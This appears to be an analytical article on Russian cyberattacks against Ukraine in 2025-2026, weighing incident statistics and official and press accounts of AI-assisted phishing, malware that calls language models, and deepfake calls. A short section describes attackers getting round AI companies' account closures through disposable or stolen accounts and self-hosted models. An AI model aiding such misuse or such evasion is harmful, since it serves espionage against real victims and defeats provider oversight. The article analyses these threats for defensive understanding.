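The SSSCIP counted 2,909 incidents in the second half of 2025, 109 (4%) fewer than in the first half. This was the first time since the full-scale invasion began that the count fell from the first half of a year to the second. No incidents were critical and five were of high severity, compared with one critical and six high-severity incidents in the previous half-year. The agency suggests that Ukrainian organisations are adapting and that countermeasures are working better.

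The fall is too small to support a firm conclusion. More than half of it came from low-severity incidents, which dropped from 67 to 9. A change in how staff record minor cases could by itself have caused that drop.

Attackers' methods changed more than the number of attacks. After the "Steal & Go" thefts of the first half of the year, the agency saw attackers gradually move towards keeping their access to systems. They abused legitimate remote-access services and returned to systems they had broken into before. Some got back in because the victims had not fixed the original weakness.

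One common method used a flaw in WinRAR, a program for opening compressed archives. A rigged archive could secretly place malware in the Windows Startup folder, so it ran every time the user logged in. Details of the flaw became public in August, and by September CERT-UA was seeing emails that exploited it. The first attack CERT-UA recorded came from UAC-0010, the FSB cluster, but Sandworm and others soon used the flaw too.

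Sandworm was also hard to get rid of. After an incident at a critical infrastructure facility, the defenders reset the passwords and watched the logs. They saw repeated attempts to log in to the compromised accounts from Ukrainian internet addresses. These belonged to network devices that the attackers had taken over and were using as relays to hide their location.

The shift moved attackers away from the kind of program in which the SSSCIP had found signs of AI. A language model can easily write a short script that copies files and exits. Staying in a network for months depends more on stolen passwords and hijacked devices, and the agency does not link its examples of either to AI.

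### What the incident types can show

The SSSCIP publishes the main types of incident as percentages. Multiplying these by the totals gives counts that could be off by about 15 in either direction because of rounding.

| Type of incident | H2 2024 | H1 2025 | H2 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware distribution | 1,105 | 995 | 1,045 |
| Phishing | 490 | 815 | 900 |
| Malware infection | 335 | 635 | 350 |
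| Account compromise | 145 | 165 | 260 |
| System compromise | 60 | 80 | 100 |

These estimates closely match CERT-UA's totals for all of 2025. UNN's *Hackers change tactics* gives 2,058 cases of malware distribution, 1,727 of phishing, 988 infections and 425 compromised accounts, and the two half-years in the table add up to within 1% of each figure.

The growth in phishing looks most like an effect of AI. Cases doubled from 843 in 2024 to 1,727 in 2025, according to UNN. About 355 of the 2024 cases came in the first half of the year and about 490 in the second, and phishing grew in every half-year after that first one. This fits with Potii's account, which says attackers began using AI for phishing messages in 2024. But the count would also have risen if attackers had sent more of the same kind of emails as before, or if CERT-UA had caught more of them.

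Malware infections, by contrast, nearly doubled in the first half of 2025 and then fell by almost half. If AI-written malware caused the rise, something else must have outweighed its effect a few months later, because there is no sign that attackers stopped using AI that summer.

The SSSCIP attributes the fall to more careful users and its own blocking of threats. But compromised accounts rose by about 60% in the same period. By this measure, which the agency used in its previous report, either users' security habits got worse or attackers got better at fooling them.

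None of these series can show how much AI contributed to the attacks, because their categories describe what happened to the victim. A phishing email counts once whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. To measure AI's role, analysts would have to record which messages and programs showed signs of AI use and how sure they were.

The agency's coverage of attacks also keeps changing. It warns that the apparent fall in attacks on the defence sector is misleading, because military cyber units now handle many of those incidents themselves. A law of March 2025 requires system owners to report all incidents to a response team, and the government adopted many of the detailed rules only in November and December. Better reporting could raise later totals even if attacks did not increase.

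The incident count rose again in the first half of 2026, but the size of the rise is unclear. In September, the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение reported 3,137 incidents, 8% more than in the previous half-year, in *У першому півріччі CERT-UA зафіксувала 3137 кіберінцидентів* (2026). In July, its *На 10% зросла кількість опрацьованих CERT-UA кіберінцидентів в першому півріччі* (2026) had given CERT-UA's figure for the same months as 3,309. CERT-UA may have removed duplicates or reclassified cases in between. Compared with the first half of 2025, the count rose 4% by the September figure and nearly 10% by the July one.

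The SSSCIP released its report on those six months on 30 September 2026. Infections made up 15% of incidents, or about 470 using the lower total. That was a rise of about 120, which reversed about two-fifths of the drop in late 2025.

System compromises also rose, from about 100 to about 140. "Social engineering", meaning the manipulation of people, accounted for another 31% of incidents and may be a broader category than phishing.

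The agency's examples are fake websites that imitated CERT-UA, parliament's document system and Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology platform. They offered visitors a "security update" that gave the attackers remote access. The July item in Компьютерное Обозрение adds that attackers increasingly use AI to make such campaigns larger and more convincing, but gives no figures.

### Accounts of continued AI use

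Potii gave the clearest official timeline in his interview with Estonia's RIA in February 2026. He said hackers had mainly used AI for phishing messages in 2024, and that in 2025 his agency saw malware created with AI and malware that used AI while running. He also said CERT-UA had begun tracking about 20 new clusters that year, and that Russia was recruiting more people for attacks, "often compensating for a lack of quality with quantity".

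In May 2026, Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council, through which the president coordinates cybersecurity, published a fuller account. Its review of the country's cyber defences, *Огляд національної системи кібербезпеки України 2025*, describes a "qualitative leap" in Russia's use of AI during 2025. The council writes that Russia had previously used AI to generate fake news, but in 2025 it began putting language models directly into malware.

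It names the LAMEHUG malware as evidence. The council calls such programs "invisible" to traditional defences, but this is an overstatement because LAMEHUG contains fixed instructions and tokens. Potii used the same example, so the two accounts don't independently confirm a wider trend.

The council also writes that Russian hackers use public AI services and models run on their own machines to research targets, write malware and automate attacks. It argues that this lets Russia expand its operations and employ more people with less skill. Potii's remark about quantity fits that argument, but he did not say that AI was the reason. Testing the argument would require evidence about the operators, such as novices carrying out attacks that once needed experts, and the council's passage on AI includes none.

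The review combined published sources with interviews, the council's own incident data and a March 2026 survey of nearly 100 state bodies, but by its own account it used only open information. Some of its claims about AI may therefore repeat what security companies had already published rather than add new evidence.

According to The Record, the council says that Russian operators used AI to add features to ScopeCreep, a backdoor (a program that gives an attacker hidden access to a computer). The features reportedly help it avoid detection and gain higher privileges on a machine. The Record does not name a Ukrainian victim or connect the program with a Russian agency, so ScopeCreep is an example of Russian hackers improving malware with AI but weaker evidence about the attacks on Ukraine.

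In May 2026, the security company WithSecure described a group called GREYVIBE, which has used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini since August 2025 in attacks on Ukrainian military, government and civilian targets. The group used the chatbots to help with phishing, malware and its online infrastructure, and it stole data in the attacks. OECD's *Russian-Linked GREYVIBE Hackers Use AI Tools in Cyberattacks on Ukraine* summarises the case.

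If that is right, GREYVIBE is a case of AI-assisted theft, whereas nobody has published a confirmed theft using LAMEHUG. However, the summary is AI-generated, and the OECD does not present it as an official view. GREYVIBE's ties to the Russian state also remain uncertain. The summary calls the group "linked to Russian interests", which could mean a state unit, a hired gang or sympathisers acting alone.

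AI may also play a part in the phone calls that now precede some attacks. The SSSCIP reports that APT28 and another cluster, UAC-0190, called soldiers and officials from Ukrainian numbers before sending them malicious files. The callers spoke fluent Ukrainian, used audio and video, and knew details about the person or organisation. The agency does not say whether any of the voices were artificial, and a fluent human caller is the simpler explanation when there is no recording to examine. However, the council reports AI-generated voice messages in Ukrainian, and according to The Record some were personalised deepfakes aimed at members of the armed forces.

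Suspected pro-Ukrainian hackers have apparently used AI too, sending AI-generated decoy documents to Russian defence companies, according to *Russian defense firms targeted by hackers using AI, other tactics* (Vicens, 2025).

### What AI companies can block

AI companies can close the accounts of people who misuse their services, and Google disabled assets connected with LAMEHUG's operators in 2025. The Record reports that attackers get around such measures by using disposable or stolen accounts, or by running freely available models such as Meta's Llama on servers they control.

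Companies can do more about some of these evasions than others. A hacker who opens a new ChatGPT account still sends requests to OpenAI, which can look for the same pattern and close that account too. Meta can't do this to someone who runs Llama privately, because there is no account to close. LAMEHUG fell in between because it used a free model through a company's service.

GREYVIBE reportedly used ChatGPT and Gemini, which suggests that at least some attackers still found commercial services worth the risk of exposure. Closing accounts can interrupt these attackers, but not those who have moved to private models.

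### Do attackers now have the advantage?

In passages quoted by The Record, the council argues that AI gives attackers "a strategic advantage" because they use it to automate and expand their operations, while defenders mostly use it to sort data and speed up routine work. The council also blames the developers of defensive products for not paying enough attention to real cyberwarfare.

RIA accepts that attackers used AI for phishing and malware, citing WRECKSTEEL, but judges 2025 to be the first year of the full-scale war without a cyberattack that had a major societal impact in Ukraine. In its own review, the council noted a sharp fall in critical and high-severity incidents. If AI had given attackers a decisive advantage, at least some of the figures for the most serious incidents would probably have risen.

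If the threshold for a major attack were slightly lower, 2025 would not have been an exception. RIA evidently does not count the March attack on Ukrainian Railways as major, because the trains kept running. The council lists the same attack with the one that cut off 24 million customers of the mobile operator Kyivstar in December 2023, and says that these attacks affected the lives of many citizens.

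Societal impact is also a poor measure of espionage. A stealer that copies a military unit's documents causes no queues or power cuts, and its victims may never learn what the attackers did with the files. Most of the AI use reported in Ukraine was for this kind of theft. RIA's finding is therefore evidence that AI has not made destructive attacks much more successful, but we can learn little from it about spying.

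Even for destructive attacks, one good year may be misleading. RIA warns against far-reaching conclusions because serious attacks take long, hidden preparation, and the SSSCIP's evidence of hackers seeking lasting access strengthens that warning. Potii told RIA that the number of destructive attacks had not fallen and that defenders had stopped many of them early. By his account, the defence improved while the pressure stayed the same, so AI could have helped both sides.

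News reports from autumn 2026 are inconclusive. Ilves and Rogers (2026) write that Russian AI-powered hacks are becoming more common, but they present Ukraine's defences as a model for the West. Microsoft's latest annual security report ranks Ukraine third in the world for cyberattacks, after the US and Israel (Mukhina, 2026).

That ranking may not be a change. According to the council, Microsoft's 2025 report had already ranked Ukraine third for attacks by state hacking groups, behind the same two countries, and fifth for all attacks. Ukraine has moved up two places if the new ranking covers all attacks, but has stayed where it was if the ranking covers only those by state groups. The ranking also doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI.
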